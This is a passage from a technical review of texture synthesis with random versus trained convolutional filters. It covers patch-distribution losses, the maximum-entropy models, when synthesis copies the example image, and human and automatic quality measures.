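| Trained AlexNet | 76.8 | 65.0 |
| One person predicting others | 82.6 | 69.5 |

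The random network was hardly better than the older measures, so Zhang and colleagues concluded that architecture alone can't explain the success of deep features. Training seemed crucial, but not necessarily training to recognise objects. K-means filters came within a point of trained VGG in both tests, although they had shown no clear advantage over random filters for textures.

Amir and Weiss repeated the test on artificial distortions with two changes to the random networks. They decided each choice by a vote of 20 random networks, and they subtracted the mean from every first-layer filter in each colour channel, so that uniform shifts in brightness or colour had no effect. With these changes, random VGG16 performed almost as well as the trained networks. Their simpler network, with 3 × 3 patches, six 1 × 1 layers and 1,024 maps, did slightly better than random VGG16 and clearly better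 than the older measures.

Both changes fit the patch view. Voting reduces the noise from any particular draw of weights, much as using more filters does. Zero-mean filters remove information about overall brightness, but a slight change in brightness may affect people's judgments less than it affects a pixel-based measure. The poor result of Zhang and colleagues may therefore be due more to the particular random network they used than to random features in general.

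Still, the comparison somewhat favours the random networks, which had 20 votes and adjusted filters, while the trained VGG had neither. Amir and Weiss don't report the effect of each change separately, so it is unclear whether the gain comes mainly from averaging over draws or from ignoring brightness. Choosing to ignore brightness also builds in some knowledge about human vision, though much less than a trained network contains.

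Training also gave a modest advantage on other images. *Seeing Eye to AI?* (2025) tested similarity measures on the shapes, sizes and colours of symbols in charts. Random networks generally matched human judgements slightly less well than networks trained on ImageNet.

These tests are only indirect evidence about textures. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, both altered versions come from the same image and mostly keep its layout, and their networks compare features position by position. A texture model has to treat two images as the same material even when their details are in different positions.

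### Matching patches without a network

If random networks work because they compare patch distributions, a program should be able to compare the distributions directly. Amir and Weiss built such a loss by replacing the network's kernel with a standard Gaussian one:

k(p, q) = exp(−|p − q|² / (2σ²))

This kernel depends on the actual difference between two patches, including their contrast. With it, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so the blind spot disappears. The patches are still 3 × 3 pixels and the windows 32 × 32. In the test of human judgements, with each patch's mean colour also subtracted, the loss scored about as well as trained VGG.

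The loss needs no deep network, but in practice it still uses random filters. Comparing every pair of patches would be slow, so the program approximates the Gaussian kernel with between 512 and 2,048 random filters. Each filter has a random bias, a cosine replaces the rectification, and the program averages the results over each window. This is a single-layer random network with a different nonlinearity. It performs well, which suggests that rectification matters only because it makes the filters sensitive to more than second-order statistics.

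Amir and Weiss also tested the losses by searching for the image with the lowest average loss to 50 similar images, such as slightly shifted crops of a photograph. The pixel-by-pixel loss produced a blurry average. Trained VGG, random VGG and the direct patch loss all produced much sharper images, with patch statistics about equally close to those of the originals. However, random VGG needed normalised responses and new random weights at every step to achieve this, and a fixed random network did worse. This fits the mathematics of the infinite limit, because redrawing the weights approximates an average over very many filters. It also means that one finite random network isn't always a good substitute for a trained one.

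The direct loss failed when the images in a set differed more, such as faces of ten different people. It mixed patches from all of them into an unrealistic image, while trained VGG still produced a sharp face. Random VGG also fell further behind trained VGG on such sets. Most of that difference disappeared when Amir and Weiss used trained filters in the first layer only and random weights in the rest. Most of the benefit of training therefore came from 3 × 3 filters, which are far too small to represent an eye or a mouth.

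More direct evidence for textures comes from *Generating Natural Images with Direct Patch Distributions Matching* (Elnekave and Weiss, 2022). Its method synthesises textures by matching 7 × 7 patches at several scales, starting from noise and using no trained network. At each of 300 steps per scale, the program draws 64 random filters and applies them to both the example texture and the image being synthesised. For each filter, it sorts each image's responses by size and compares the two lists. This measures the sliced Wasserstein distance, which is zero only if the patch distributions are the same. The sorted lists keep the strength of every response, whereas a Gram matrix records only average products of responses.

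Elnekave and Weiss show their textures only as examples, but they measured their results on a related task, rearranging a photograph into a new scene of the same kind. On two sets of photographs, their images were statistically closer to the originals and more varied than those of SinGAN, which trains a network on each photograph. This supports the claim that patch distributions are enough to make convincing images, though again the comparison doesn't include Gram matching with random filters.

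*A Generative Model for Texture Synthesis based on Optimal Transport* (Houdard, Papadakis and colleagues, 2020) compared patches and trained features fairly, by changing only the features and keeping the same distance between distributions and the same optimiser. One version matched raw 4 × 4 patches in the image and in three smaller copies of it, so the patches in the smallest copy covered 32 × 32 pixels of the original. The other matched trained VGG-19 features from five layers.

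Judging by eye, Houdard and colleagues found that patches reproduced colours and local statistics more faithfully than VGG-19 features and worked from any starting image, but the results were slightly too smooth. VGG-19 gave sharper textures with wrong colours and checkerboard patterns. Combining fine-scale patches with deeper VGG-19 features avoided these problems, and using all the features reproduced long-range structure slightly better still. Raw patches did well without any training, but the trained features contributed something that patches at four scales did not.

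Houdard and colleagues also report that the Gram loss produces no meaningful textures when raw patches replace the network's features. The kernel view predicts this, because the Gram matrix of raw patches contains only second-order pixel statistics and so leaves most of the patch distribution unconstrained. Small patches can be enough for a good texture, but only if the loss compares their distributions in sufficient detail. A layer of random rectified filters is one way to do that with little computation.

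## What more filters add, and when the result becomes a copy

Each filter added to a layer makes the comparison between patches finer, but also adds to the numbers the new image must match. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues found that textures generally improved as the number of feature maps rose from 363 to 3,267, but they expect that with enough independent constraints, only the example and its shifted copies will fit. How much the extra filters contribute depends almost entirely on rectification, as is easiest to see when it is left out.

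### Filters without rectification

A colour patch of 11 × 11 pixels is a list of 363 numbers. Let C be the 363 × 363 table of average products between these numbers, taken over all patches of the image. (This is the covariance of the patches, except that it keeps the mean.) Let W be the table with one filter's weights in each row. If the responses stay unrectified, the Gram matrix is

G = W C Wᵀ

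where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. The image enters this formula only through C. If W contains 363 independent filters, it has an inverse, so one can work back from G to C. Any two such sets of filters therefore fix exactly the same information about the image, whether their weights are trained or random.

Filters after the 363rd add nothing, because every further 11 × 11 colour filter is a weighted sum of the first 363. For example, suppose that a patch has only two pixels, that the average square of each is 2, and that their average product is 1. The filters (1, 1) and (1, −1) then give G_11 = 6, G_22 = 2 and G_12 = 0. The response of a third filter, (1, 0), is always half the sum of the other two responses, so the entries it adds can be calculated from theirs and are G_33 = (6 + 2)/4 = 2, G_13 = 6/2 = 3 and G_23 = 2/2 = 1.

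Even C holds much less information than its size suggests. Its 363 rows allow 66,066 different entries, but most of them repeat. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues don't give the number of distinct entries, but it can be calculated. In an image whose statistics are the same everywhere, the average product of two pixel values depends only on their colours and the offset between the pixels. Inside an 11-pixel window, horizontal and vertical offsets each run from −10 to 10, so there are 21 × 21 = 441 possible offsets.

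- Within one colour, an offset and its opposite describe the same pairs of pixels. That leaves 221 different averages per colour, or 663 for three colours.
- Between two colours the direction matters, since red to the left of green differs from green to the left of red. Each of the three pairs of colours has 441 averages, which makes 1,323.

The total is 1,986. (In a real photograph this is approximate, because pixels near the border appear in fewer windows.) Determining all of these numbers takes at least 63 filters, since 62 give only 1,953 statistics. With 3,267 unrectified filters, the Gram matrix would have more than five million different entries, all determined by the same 1,986 numbers.

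### Random-phase textures

Mongia, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *On Random Weights for Texture Generation in One Layer CNNs*, reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They split the image into waves. Each wave has a strength and a phase, which is the position of its crests. They also let the filters wrap around the image's edges, so that a window leaving on the right re-enters on the left. A filter then changes the strength and phase of each wave without mixing it with any other. In the average product of two responses, the products of different waves cancel, and what remains is

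G_ij = (1/M) Σ_k D_i(k)* D_j(k) |λ_k|²

Here λ_k is a complex number whose size is the strength of wave k and whose angle is its phase. D_i(k) is the factor by which filter i multiplies that wave, and the star marks the complex conjugate. Only |λ_k|² appears in the formula, so the phases don't affect the Gram matrix. An unrectified model therefore always has infinitely many images with zero loss.

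If the filters determine every |λ_k|, the images with zero loss are exactly those with the same wave strengths as the example and any phases at all. One can make such images without an optimiser, by computing the waves of the example, drawing new phases at random and adding the waves up again. Galerne, Gousseau and Morel (2011), in *Micro-Texture Synthesis by Phase Randomization*, offer this as a practical method for colour images. (In colour, the three channels of a wave must shift together, because products between colours do depend on the difference in phase.)

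The method works only for what Galerne and colleagues call micro-textures, which the wave strengths describe completely. A sharp edge exists because many waves line up at the same place, and random phases destroy this alignment. Their paper *Random phase textures* traces the approach to linearised versions of two early theories by Julesz, which helps explain why it shares the weakness of second-order statistics.

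Mongia and colleagues conclude that random and trained weights generate the same images with enough filters, but not with too few. For 11 × 11 colour filters, the formula with C puts "enough" at 363 independent filters at most. But 11 × 11 filters can't determine all the wave strengths, however many are used. A greyscale image of 256 × 256 pixels has 32,770 separate strengths, and 11 × 11 windows provide only 221 numbers about them. The filters would have to be at least 129 pixels wide, just over half the width of the image, before their windows contained every possible offset. A model with small unrectified filters is therefore less constrained than a random-phase texture. It fixes how pixels correlate only up to ten pixels apart.

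### What rectification adds

Rectification restores information about the phases. Setting the negative half of a wave to zero leaves a row of separate bumps, which contain new waves at twice the original frequency and at higher multiples. A coarse filter's rectified response can then correlate with that of a filter tuned to waves half as long, and their average product depends on whether their crests coincide. Without rectification, this product would be zero for any phases.

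In *Generalized Rectifier Wavelet Covariance Models For Texture Synthesis*, Brochard, Zhang and Mallat (2022) prove a general version of this for wavelets, which are oriented wave-like filters at several scales. Products of rectified responses contain a series of relations between the phases at different scales. They also contain all the second-order statistics if the set includes each filter's negative, because a response r equals max(r, 0) − max(−r, 0), so one can rebuild the unrectified products from the rectified ones. Brochard and colleagues note that the random-filter model has nearly the same form as their model, with random filters in place of wavelets.

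The step from 363 to 3,267 filters can therefore add new information only through rectification. Even without rectification, though, the extra filters could change how much the loss penalises a near miss, which might help the optimiser. With 363 random filters, some patterns in the patches hardly affect the loss because the filters happen to respond weakly to them. The response energy typically differs by a factor of more than a million between the patterns that produce the strongest and weakest responses. With 3,267 filters, this factor falls to about 4.

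The Fourier filters that Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues also tried don't have this complication. If their wave patterns are orthogonal and equally strong, as in a standard Fourier basis, the small and large sets both respond equally to all patterns. Without rectification, both sets would then give the same relative loss for every image. Any improvement from the larger Fourier set must therefore come from rectification, which is probably also the main cause of the improvement with random filters.

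### A theorem about copies

Mongia and colleagues then ask which images have exactly the same Gram matrix as the example when the filter responses are rectified. They simplify the image to a row of n values joined in a ring and use filters with n weights. Shifting the row around the ring shifts every feature map by the same amount, so all shifted versions of the example have the same Gram matrix. Their theorem states that, for almost every row, the probability that only its shifted versions share its Gram matrix approaches one as the number of random filters grows.

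The proof uses filters that respond at only one position. If n filters each have a single positive response, all at different positions, their maps don't overlap, so the product between any two is zero. In another row with the same Gram matrix, these n maps also can't be blank or overlap. There are only n positions, so each map must have exactly one positive response, whose size is given by the filter's diagonal entry. Each filter therefore gives a linear equation that sets a known weighted sum of the row's values equal to a known number. With n such sets of filters, the products between sets identify which filters respond at the same position. Each position then has n independent equations, enough to determine all n values. The equations don't determine which position is which, so the row is known only up to a shift.

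This takes an unrealistic number of filters. If the signs of the n responses are independent, the probability that a random filter responds only at one chosen position is 1/2ⁿ, and the proof requires n such filters for every position. This means drawing about n × 2ⁿ random filters, or 21 million for a row of 20 values. Mongia and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, which means that far fewer filters may be enough. They also acknowledge that the optimiser may end in a local minimum, which the theorem does not cover.

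Filter size is a more basic limit. The equations determine the whole row only because each filter covers the whole row. An 11 × 11 filter that responded at a single position would constrain only the patch there.

Considering patches gives the same result more directly, and also works in two dimensions. With infinitely many random filters, an exact match fixes how contrast energy is distributed across patch shapes. If the filters are as large as a wrapped image, each patch is the entire image in a shifted position, so only shifts of the example can match. If the filters are 11 × 11, the match fixes only the distribution for patches of that size. This can still be a severe restriction, although the repetition in a texture leaves some freedom to rearrange the patches.

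### Counting statistics against pixels

A simpler way to judge the risk of copying is to compare the number of statistics with the number of values the optimiser can change, which is 196,608 for a 256 × 256 colour image.

| Feature maps | Statistics | Share of the number of pixel values |
|---|---|---|
| 363 | 66,066 | 34% |
| 1,024 | 524,800 | 267% |
| 3,267 | 5,338,278 | 2,715% |

The statistics start to outnumber the pixel values at 627 maps. With fewer maps, many other images normally match the example's statistics exactly. With 363, for instance, there are at least 130,542 independent ways to change the image slightly without changing the Gram matrix. With 627 or more, there can be enough equations to make the example the only solution.

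Whether they do depends on how many of the equations are independent. In the extreme case, without rectification, 1,986 numbers determine all of the more than five million statistics. Rectification removes much of this redundancy, but each pixel still affects many overlapping windows, and similar filters still give similar responses. The count also applies only to exact matches, which an optimiser starting from noise may never find.

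A low count doesn't guarantee variety either. The 130,542 free directions might consist mostly of noise too faint to notice, in which case all the samples would look alike.

Making the new image larger is one way to reduce the risk of copying. The Gram matrix is an average, so its size doesn't depend on the size of the image. A colour image of 419 × 419 pixels has more values than 1,024 maps have statistics. For 3,267 maps, the image would have to be 1,334 × 1,334 pixels. An image larger than the example could still repeat pieces of it, but the two couldn't be identical.

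### Copying in images

Brochard and colleagues varied the number of statistics while keeping the same kind of rectified filter. Their small model compares only neighbouring scales. The intermediate model compares all scales and also responses at positions some distance apart. The large model adds more combinations of phases. The counts below follow from their formulas, for greyscale images with 65,536 pixels.

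| Model | Statistics, at most | Share of the number of pixels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3,856 | 6% | Shapes and contours less well reproduced |
| Intermediate | 39,360 | 60% | Most of the structure, with less copying than the large model |
| Large | 157,440 | 240% | Recognisable patches of the example |

This fits the simple count well, but their other results don't. They also ran the random multi-scale network of Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues on greyscale textures, using 524,800 statistics, eight times the number of pixels. The only visible copying they found was of logos near the edge of some photographs. They could have missed copied patches by eye, but a copy of the whole texture would have been obvious.

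Brochard and colleagues also found black-and-white images that only the model of Portilla and Simoncelli reproduced exactly, although it has far fewer statistics than the others. Its correlations between nearby positions caused the copying. When they removed these correlations, the model no longer always returned the original. So copying can depend more on which statistics a model uses than on how many. It also depends on the image, because far fewer images can satisfy a given set of averages if every pixel has to be black or white.

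The scale of the largest filters strongly affected the results. Brochard and colleagues changed only the number of scales in a colour model. With four scales, the largest structures covered about 16 pixels, and the model failed to reproduce large bubbles. With five, it did well. With six, for structures of about 64 pixels, the result was almost identical to the example. The number of statistics also rose, from about 354,000 with five scales to 593,000 with six, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of scale. But they attribute the near-copy to the large-scale statistics in particular. A 256-pixel image has room for only a few structures 64 pixels wide, so an average over them describes those particular structures more than the texture in general.

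The same reasoning may apply to the exact reconstructions that Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues saw with deeper random networks. They call this evidence anecdotal and don't describe the networks. Depth increases both the receptive field and the number of statistics, so without those details we can't tell which was responsible.

Image borders can make copying more likely. On a ring, which has no borders, all shifted versions of the example match equally well. But Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues subtract ImageNet's mean colour from the image and then pad it with zeros, which surrounds it with a plain frame in that colour. A window that overlaps the frame contains a straight edge on a particular side, so its responses carry information about what belongs next to that side of the image. In a 256 × 256 image, 8% of the 11 × 11 windows overlap the frame, compared with 38% of the 55 × 55 windows used in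 the multi-scale network. The largest filters, which are best at reproducing large structures, therefore also provide the most information about position.

Other texture models are known to use this information. Abdellatif, Elsheikh and Menke (2023), in *Local Padding in Patch-Based GANs for Seamless Infinite-Sized Texture Synthesis*, report that generative adversarial networks, which learn to make images by trying to fool a second network, encode position through zero padding. Brochard and colleagues avoid padding by averaging only over windows away from the edges, yet their model also reproduced the logos. They suspect the treatment of borders, but a simpler reason may be that the logo's patches belong to the example's patch distribution, so a model that matches this distribution has to reproduce something like the logo somewhere.

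### Copying in sound

The clearest cases of copying with random filters come from sound. Antognini and colleagues use six random networks with 512 feature maps each, which give 787,968 statistics in total. Their spectrograms contain about 64,000 values per second, so the statistics outnumber the values in any recording shorter than about 12 seconds.

To preserve rhythm, Antognini and colleagues added a term that compares each feature map with a delayed version of itself, for delays between 0.2 and 2 seconds. This adds roughly 1.4 million statistics. The resulting copies were often shifted in time, by about 2 seconds for wind chimes and 3.25 seconds for speech. Such shifts are expected on the ring, where a shift leaves every feature map's statistics unchanged.

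An earlier remedy, which Sendik and Cohen-Or had proposed for images, rewards any difference between the two sets of feature maps at the same positions. A shifted copy earns this reward in full. Antognini and colleagues therefore designed a penalty that considers every possible shift s:

L_div = max over s of [ Σ_i Σ_m F_im² / Σ_i Σ_m (F̂_i,m+s − F_im)² ]

F is the response to the original and F̂ is the response to the new sound. If some shift makes the two nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero and the penalty is very large. The penalty applies only in the first 100 of 2,000 iterations, because keeping it longer lowered the quality.

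They also applied the same formula to the finished spectrograms to measure copying. A higher score means the result is closer to the original.

| Method | Rhythmic sounds | Pitched sounds | Other sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original converted to a spectrogram and back | 21.4 | 29.7 | 22.7 |
| Earlier model with hand-chosen statistics | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Random networks, Gram loss only | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
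| With rhythm term | 3.4 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| With rhythm term and weak penalty | 3.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| With rhythm term and strong penalty | 5.0 | 4.9 | 3.9 |

With the Gram loss alone, the random networks' results scored far from a true copy, even though the networks have more statistics than most short recordings have values. Adding the rhythm term brought the results closer to the originals in all three groups. For rhythmic sounds, the score rose with each increase in the penalty, although Antognini and colleagues write that a stronger penalty generally lowers it.

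Where the penalty did prevent copying, it also reduced quality. The wind chimes lost the hard onset of each note, and the speech became echoey, with several speech sounds overlapping. Speech may be an unfair test, because it isn't a texture and a faithful model of it leaves little room for variation.

Filter width led to a similar trade-off. Narrow filters produced new but poor sounds, while wide ones tended to reproduce the original. With 32 filters per network, the sounds didn't vary over time. Networks needed 128 filters to produce reasonable textures and 512 to reproduce the onset of the chimes. More filters clearly improved these sounds, but whether the result was a copy depended more on the range of filter widths.

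### The maximum-entropy ideal

Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues respond to the worry about copying by arguing that the statistics are soft constraints, which an image only has to match approximately. This departs from the maximum-entropy ideal, in which a model has as much variety as the statistics allow and no structure beyond what they require. Zhao and Simoncelli's 2026 texture model is still based on that ideal.

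*Maximum entropy methods for texture synthesis* (De Bortoli, Desolneux and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of model. In the microcanonical model, every image has exactly the example's statistics. In the macrocanonical model, only the average over all generated images has to match. Suppose the example is a row of 100 coin flips with 60 heads. The microcanonical model picks at random among all rows with exactly 60 heads. The macrocanonical model flips a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, so the share of heads typically varies by about 5 percentage points. In a row of a million flips, it typically varies by only 0.05 percentage points, and the two models are practically the same.

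For unrectified filters that determine all the wave strengths, the microcanonical and macrocanonical versions each have an exact solution. The microcanonical solution is the random-phase texture. The macrocanonical solution blends many copies of the example, each shifted to a different position and multiplied by a random number. Galerne and colleagues had proved that the two are different random processes, although textures made from the same example looked alike. Whether the constraint is exact therefore matters little for such textures.

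With rectification there is no such formula, and with too many statistics the macrocanonical model may not exist. De Bortoli and colleagues prove that it exists for a rectified network if, among other conditions, the statistics respond independently to small changes of the example, which is impossible when there are more statistics than pixel values. The model may still exist when this condition fails, but they also describe a case in which it doesn't. If some combination of the statistics is lowest at the example and higher for practically every other image, the average can match only if every sample is the example. Requiring the statistics to match only on average therefore doesn't always prevent copying.

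Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues make a related criticism of the minimax entropy principle, under which one uses as many constraints as possible to bring the model closer to the true texture. This is good practice if one knows the true averages, but a single finite photograph provides only estimates, and each added statistic brings its own error. Matching all of them exactly reproduces the chance details of that photograph.

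De Bortoli and colleagues also tried to sample from the macrocanonical model directly. Their algorithm alternates between updating the image with some added noise and adjusting the weight on each statistic. It used 2,688 average responses of VGG-19 instead of Gram matrices, and the textures looked good. But the weights had not settled after 100,000 steps, and a single run changed the image too slowly to produce entirely different samples.

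Replacing the trained filters with Gaussian ones of the same mean and variance gave results that were no longer visually satisfying. The paper shows this for one example image, and the cause may be the poor scaling that can spoil a deep random network. Still, the result suggests that random filters may need the much larger number of products in the Gram matrix to match what trained filters can do with a few thousand averages. If so, leaving out the training brings a risk of copying.

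The usual method, gradient descent from noise, doesn't sample from either maximum-entropy model. *Multiscale Sparse Microcanonical Models* (2018) presents it as a substitute that takes less computation and proves that it keeps many of the same symmetries. *Macrocanonical Models for Texture Synthesis* (2019) gives the intuition that the starting noise provides the variety and the descent enforces the constraints. But the descent isn't guaranteed to reach all matching images equally often. De Bortoli and colleagues illustrate this with a problem that has three solutions, −1, 0 and 1.5. Ideal sampling would choose each a third of the time. They tried three kinds of starting noise, and none produced all three solutions equally often.

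The descent can also destroy variety when it matches very few statistics. In *Mean-Field Microcanonical Gradient Descent*, Häggbom, Karlsmark and Andén (2024) matched only the average square and the average product of neighbouring values in random series where each value depends slightly on the one before. Real series of this kind differ noticeably in both statistics, but the descent pushed every sample towards the same two numbers. The samples came closest to the true distribution after 36 steps, then lost variety faster than they gained accuracy. Even at 36 steps, both variety and accuracy were unsatisfactory.

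Their remedy is to generate a batch of samples together and match only the average of their statistics:

L = ‖ (1/B) Σ_b Φ(x_b) − Φ(example) ‖²

where B is the number of samples x_b and Φ is the list of statistics. Individual samples can then miss the target in different directions, as real ones do. With 128 samples, the distance from the true distribution fell in all 20 combinations of process and statistics that they tested. In the example with two statistics it fell from 2.76 to 0.09, but in several other cases it hardly changed. *From few to many maps* (2025) uses the same method for maps of the sky, because the ordinary descent gives maps that are too similar to the original.

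The method would be easy to try with random filters, since it changes only the loss. It would relax the match without requiring an arbitrary choice of when to stop, and comparing its samples with ordinary ones would show how much variety exact matching removes. The risk is that a batch can have the right average while some of its images look wrong. Time series are a lenient test of this risk, because nobody judges them by eye.

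## How good random-filter textures are when measured

Measures of texture quality reward different things, so whether random filters appear to make textures nearly as good as VGG-19's depends on the measure used and on whether anyone checked for copying. Suppose a program returns the example itself, shifted 40 pixels to the left. This is worthless as a new sample, yet its VGG-19 Gram loss would be close to zero, and people would agree that it shows the same material. A score that compares the two images position by position would usually be poor, but it would be just as poor for a convincing new sample.

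### The Gram loss of trained VGG

In 2016, Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues used the VGG-19 loss to measure texture quality because VGG-19's textures look so good. They inferred that its statistics approximate how different two textures look to people. The quality of the textures only partly supports this inference, because it shows that images with a very low loss tend to look right, but not that the better-looking of two imperfect images will have the lower loss.

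On the grids, the random-filter samples had a lower VGG-19 loss than the samples made by minimising that loss, so the optimiser failed to find images with lower loss that existed. The preprint does not report starting the optimiser from the random-filter sample, which would have been a useful further test. If the grid had stayed intact while the loss kept falling, that would have clearly shown that VGG-19's statistics are compatible with a good grid.

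The low loss is much weaker evidence of quality. The example itself has a loss of zero, so a sample can get a low loss by resembling it too closely. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues took the low loss as a sign that their synthesis favours similarity and loses variability. This is hard to judge for grids because a perfectly regular grid can continue in only one way, so any faithful sample is nearly a shifted copy.

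### What people can tell apart

Wallis, Funke and colleagues (2017) ran the most careful human test of trained features, reported in *A parametric texture model based on deep convolutional features closely matches texture appearance for humans*. They took twelve greyscale photographs, including gravel, bricks, grass, roof tiles and a pile of sweets, and used each model to synthesise ten new images from each photograph.

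In each trial, an observer saw three round patches around the centre of the screen. Two came from the photograph and one from a synthetic image, or the reverse, and the observer had to pick the patch that was produced differently from the other two. The odd patch could be real or synthetic, so always picking the most natural-looking one would not work. The two patches from the same source never overlapped, so observers had to compare materials instead of matching details. An observer who couldn't tell the synthetic texture from the real one would be right a third of the time.

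Observers saw the patches either for 200 milliseconds while looking at the centre, or for two seconds, when they could look directly at each patch. Two of the researchers completed 3,600 trials each, and ten people who did not know the purpose of the study completed 720 each.

| Viewing condition | Textures matched by VGG-19 | Textures matched by Portilla and Simoncelli's model |
|---|---|---|
| 200 milliseconds, eyes fixed | 10 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
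| 2 seconds, eyes free | 9 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

At a glance, the hand-chosen statistics did as well as the trained features, using about 1,000 numbers instead of as many as 306,000, but VGG-19 was clearly better when viewers had time to look. Counting the matches involves some judgement. *Visual Processing and Latent Representations in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Funke, 2023) gives five textures instead of four for the older model, probably because of the roof tiles, on which the older model did better than VGG-19.

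VGG-19 failed on the roof tiles, a metal floor and the sweets. The tiles and metal have a regular pattern across the whole image, and both improved greatly when the program also matched the example's power spectrum (the strength of each spatial frequency). One observer could still often spot the synthetic metal. No model produced convincing sweets, which are large, glossy and partly hidden behind one another.

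Wallis and colleagues also varied the number of VGG-19 layers, starting with conv1_1 and adding the first layer of each later block. The table shows how this affected observers' odds of a correct answer (the number of correct answers per wrong one) when they had two seconds.

| Layer added | Region covered by its features | Odds of spotting the odd patch |
|---|---|---|
| conv2_1 | 10 × 10 pixels | Divided by about 22 |
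| conv3_1 | 24 × 24 | Divided by about 1.9 |
| conv4_1 | 68 × 68 | Divided by about 1.5 |
| conv5_1 | 156 × 156 | No clear change |

Features that cover 10 × 10 pixels, about the size of a standard random filter, gave by far the largest improvement. This fits the view that people recognise a texture mostly from small patches. The later layers still matter, because a texture passes this test only when observers find nothing wrong with it.

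A program that copied the photograph would also pass the test, because the patches never overlap. To check for copying, Wallis and colleagues took pieces of the synthetic images, at three sizes from 32 to 128 pixels, and searched each photograph for the closest match. The synthetic pieces were no closer to the photograph than different parts of the photograph were to one another, so copying doesn't explain VGG-19's success.

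Wallis and colleagues did not test the random-filter model with observers, and judged it only by looking at the published images. They point out that it has about two million random parameters, more than any model they tested. That figure is the number of filter weights in the multi-scale network. A new image has to match 524,800 statistics, which is still more than the 306,000 in their largest VGG-19 model. They suggest measuring the value of learned features by testing textures from trained and random filters on human observers, with and without compressing the statistics.

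No published experiment of this kind seems to exist. A more recent study, *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026), uses a similar odd-one-out test with 200-millisecond presentations but does not list random-filter textures among its sets. Zhao and Simoncelli's baselines include VGG-19 and the model of Portilla and Simoncelli, but not the random-filter model. The claim that people find random-filter textures nearly as good as those from trained networks therefore rests on researchers' impressions of example images.

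The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. It could reuse the design of Wallis and colleagues with a new set of synthetic images. Their version with four VGG-19 layers uses the same layers that He and colleagues used with random weights. Checking that the synthetic images don't copy the original would be essential, because random-filter models can have more statistics than the image has pixel values.

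### Automatic scores

Without human observers, researchers compare each synthetic texture with its example using image-similarity scores. Four of them are common in this field:

- SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small windows at the same position in both images. Identical images score 1.
- LPIPS compares the features of a trained network position by position, and lower values mean greater similarity. Zhang and colleagues introduced it together with their human judgements.
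- DISTS also compares VGG features, but partly through each feature map's average over the whole image, so it is more tolerant of details that have moved. Lower is better.
- DreamSim compares whole images using networks adjusted to human judgements of similarity, mostly for pictures of objects. Lower is better.

An exact copy gets the best possible value on all four metrics, so none of them measures variability. For a good new sample, SSIM will usually be close to zero, while the other three can still detect a resemblance.

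### The comparison by DuTell and colleagues

The most systematic scores for random filters come from DuTell and colleagues, who included the random-filter model as a baseline for their own. Their model, GramStatTexNet, applies designed filters at six scales and four orientations to each of three colour channels. Each filter produces three maps: two responses a quarter of a wave apart, and their combined strength. These account for 216 (6 × 4 × 3 × 3) of the 240 maps used to compute the model's 28,929 statistics. The other 24 contain fine detail and blurred versions of the image. Like rectification in a random network, the strength maps let the model capture more than second-order pixel statistics, which are all that products of the other maps contain.

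The textures come from the Describable Textures Dataset, which sorts photographs into 47 categories such as "cracked" and "honeycombed". DuTell and colleagues picked three photographs at random from each category, 141 in all, and reduced them to 256 × 256 pixels. They also report detailed results for 11 textures from different categories.

The random-filter textures came from a PyTorch translation of the original code, run for 20,000 iterations with the Prodigy optimiser. The original experiments used up to 2,000 iterations of L-BFGS-B. The reported 524,800 statistics correspond to 1,024 feature maps. That number fits both the multi-scale network and the weaker network with 1,024 filters of 11 × 11 pixels, and the paper doesn't specify which was used.

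The table shows the averages over the 11 textures. The values in brackets leave out one of them, a polka-dot pattern.

| Model | Statistics | DISTS (lower is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | DreamSim (lower is better) | SSIM (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 852,000 | 0.21 (0.20) | 0.51 (0.51) | 0.15 (0.16) | 0.05 (0.04) |
| Random filters | 524,800 | 0.25 (0.25) | 0.49 (0.52) | 0.15 (0.16) | 0.15 (0.10) |
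| GramStatTexNet | 28,929 | 0.29 (0.28) | 0.53 (0.54) | 0.22 (0.23) | 0.12 (0.10) |
| Portilla and Simoncelli, in colour | about 8,400 | 0.36 (0.35) | 0.63 (0.63) | 0.30 (0.31) | 0.08 (0.07) |
| µNCA | 588 | 0.41 (0.39) | 0.64 (0.63) | 0.39 (0.35) | 0.15 (0.14) |

The last model, µNCA, is a small program trained separately on each texture, in which every pixel repeatedly updates itself according to its neighbours.

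Taken at face value, the scores put random filters much closer to VGG-19 than to Portilla and Simoncelli's model. Random filters close about three quarters of the gap between those two models on DISTS and all of it on DreamSim, and they are slightly ahead of VGG-19 on LPIPS. For the 141 textures, DuTell and colleagues also describe the random-filter model as slightly better than their designed-filter model, though it uses 18 times as many statistics.

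### Which scores to trust

DISTS and LPIPS use VGG features, which may explain part of VGG-19's lead on DISTS. DreamSim doesn't use VGG, and the two models score the same on it.

SSIM is close to useless here. µNCA matches the random filters on SSIM and scores far better than VGG-19, but it has the worst value in the table on each of the other three scores. DuTell and colleagues also report that its textures lose a great deal of detail. SSIM compares images position by position, and such scores often favour smooth images because sharp details in the wrong place count as errors.

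The same problem affects three of the four scores that DuTell and colleagues added as neutral between their filters and VGG-19. VIF, GMSD and HaarPSI also compare the images position by position, so they penalize a texture whose details have moved. GramStatTexNet beat VGG-19 on these three scores in 41 to 44 of the 47 categories. On the fourth score, which compares only the two images' power spectra and ignores position, GramStatTexNet won in only 32 categories.

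On this fourth score, which compares power spectra, random filters did best of all the models, with an average distance of 1.57 against 2.05 for VGG-19. This is their clearest win on a measure that doesn't depend on position or use VGG features. However, a random-phase texture would score almost perfectly even if it had lost every edge, so the result shows only that random filters reproduce second-order statistics well.

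### The polka dots

For each score, the random-filter model's result on the polka-dot texture alone can be calculated from the two averages. The mean SSIM is 0.15 over all eleven textures, which totals 1.65, and 0.10 over the ten others, which totals 1.00. The polka-dot sample must therefore have scored about 0.65, though the published averages are rounded, so the true value could be from about 0.55 to 0.75.

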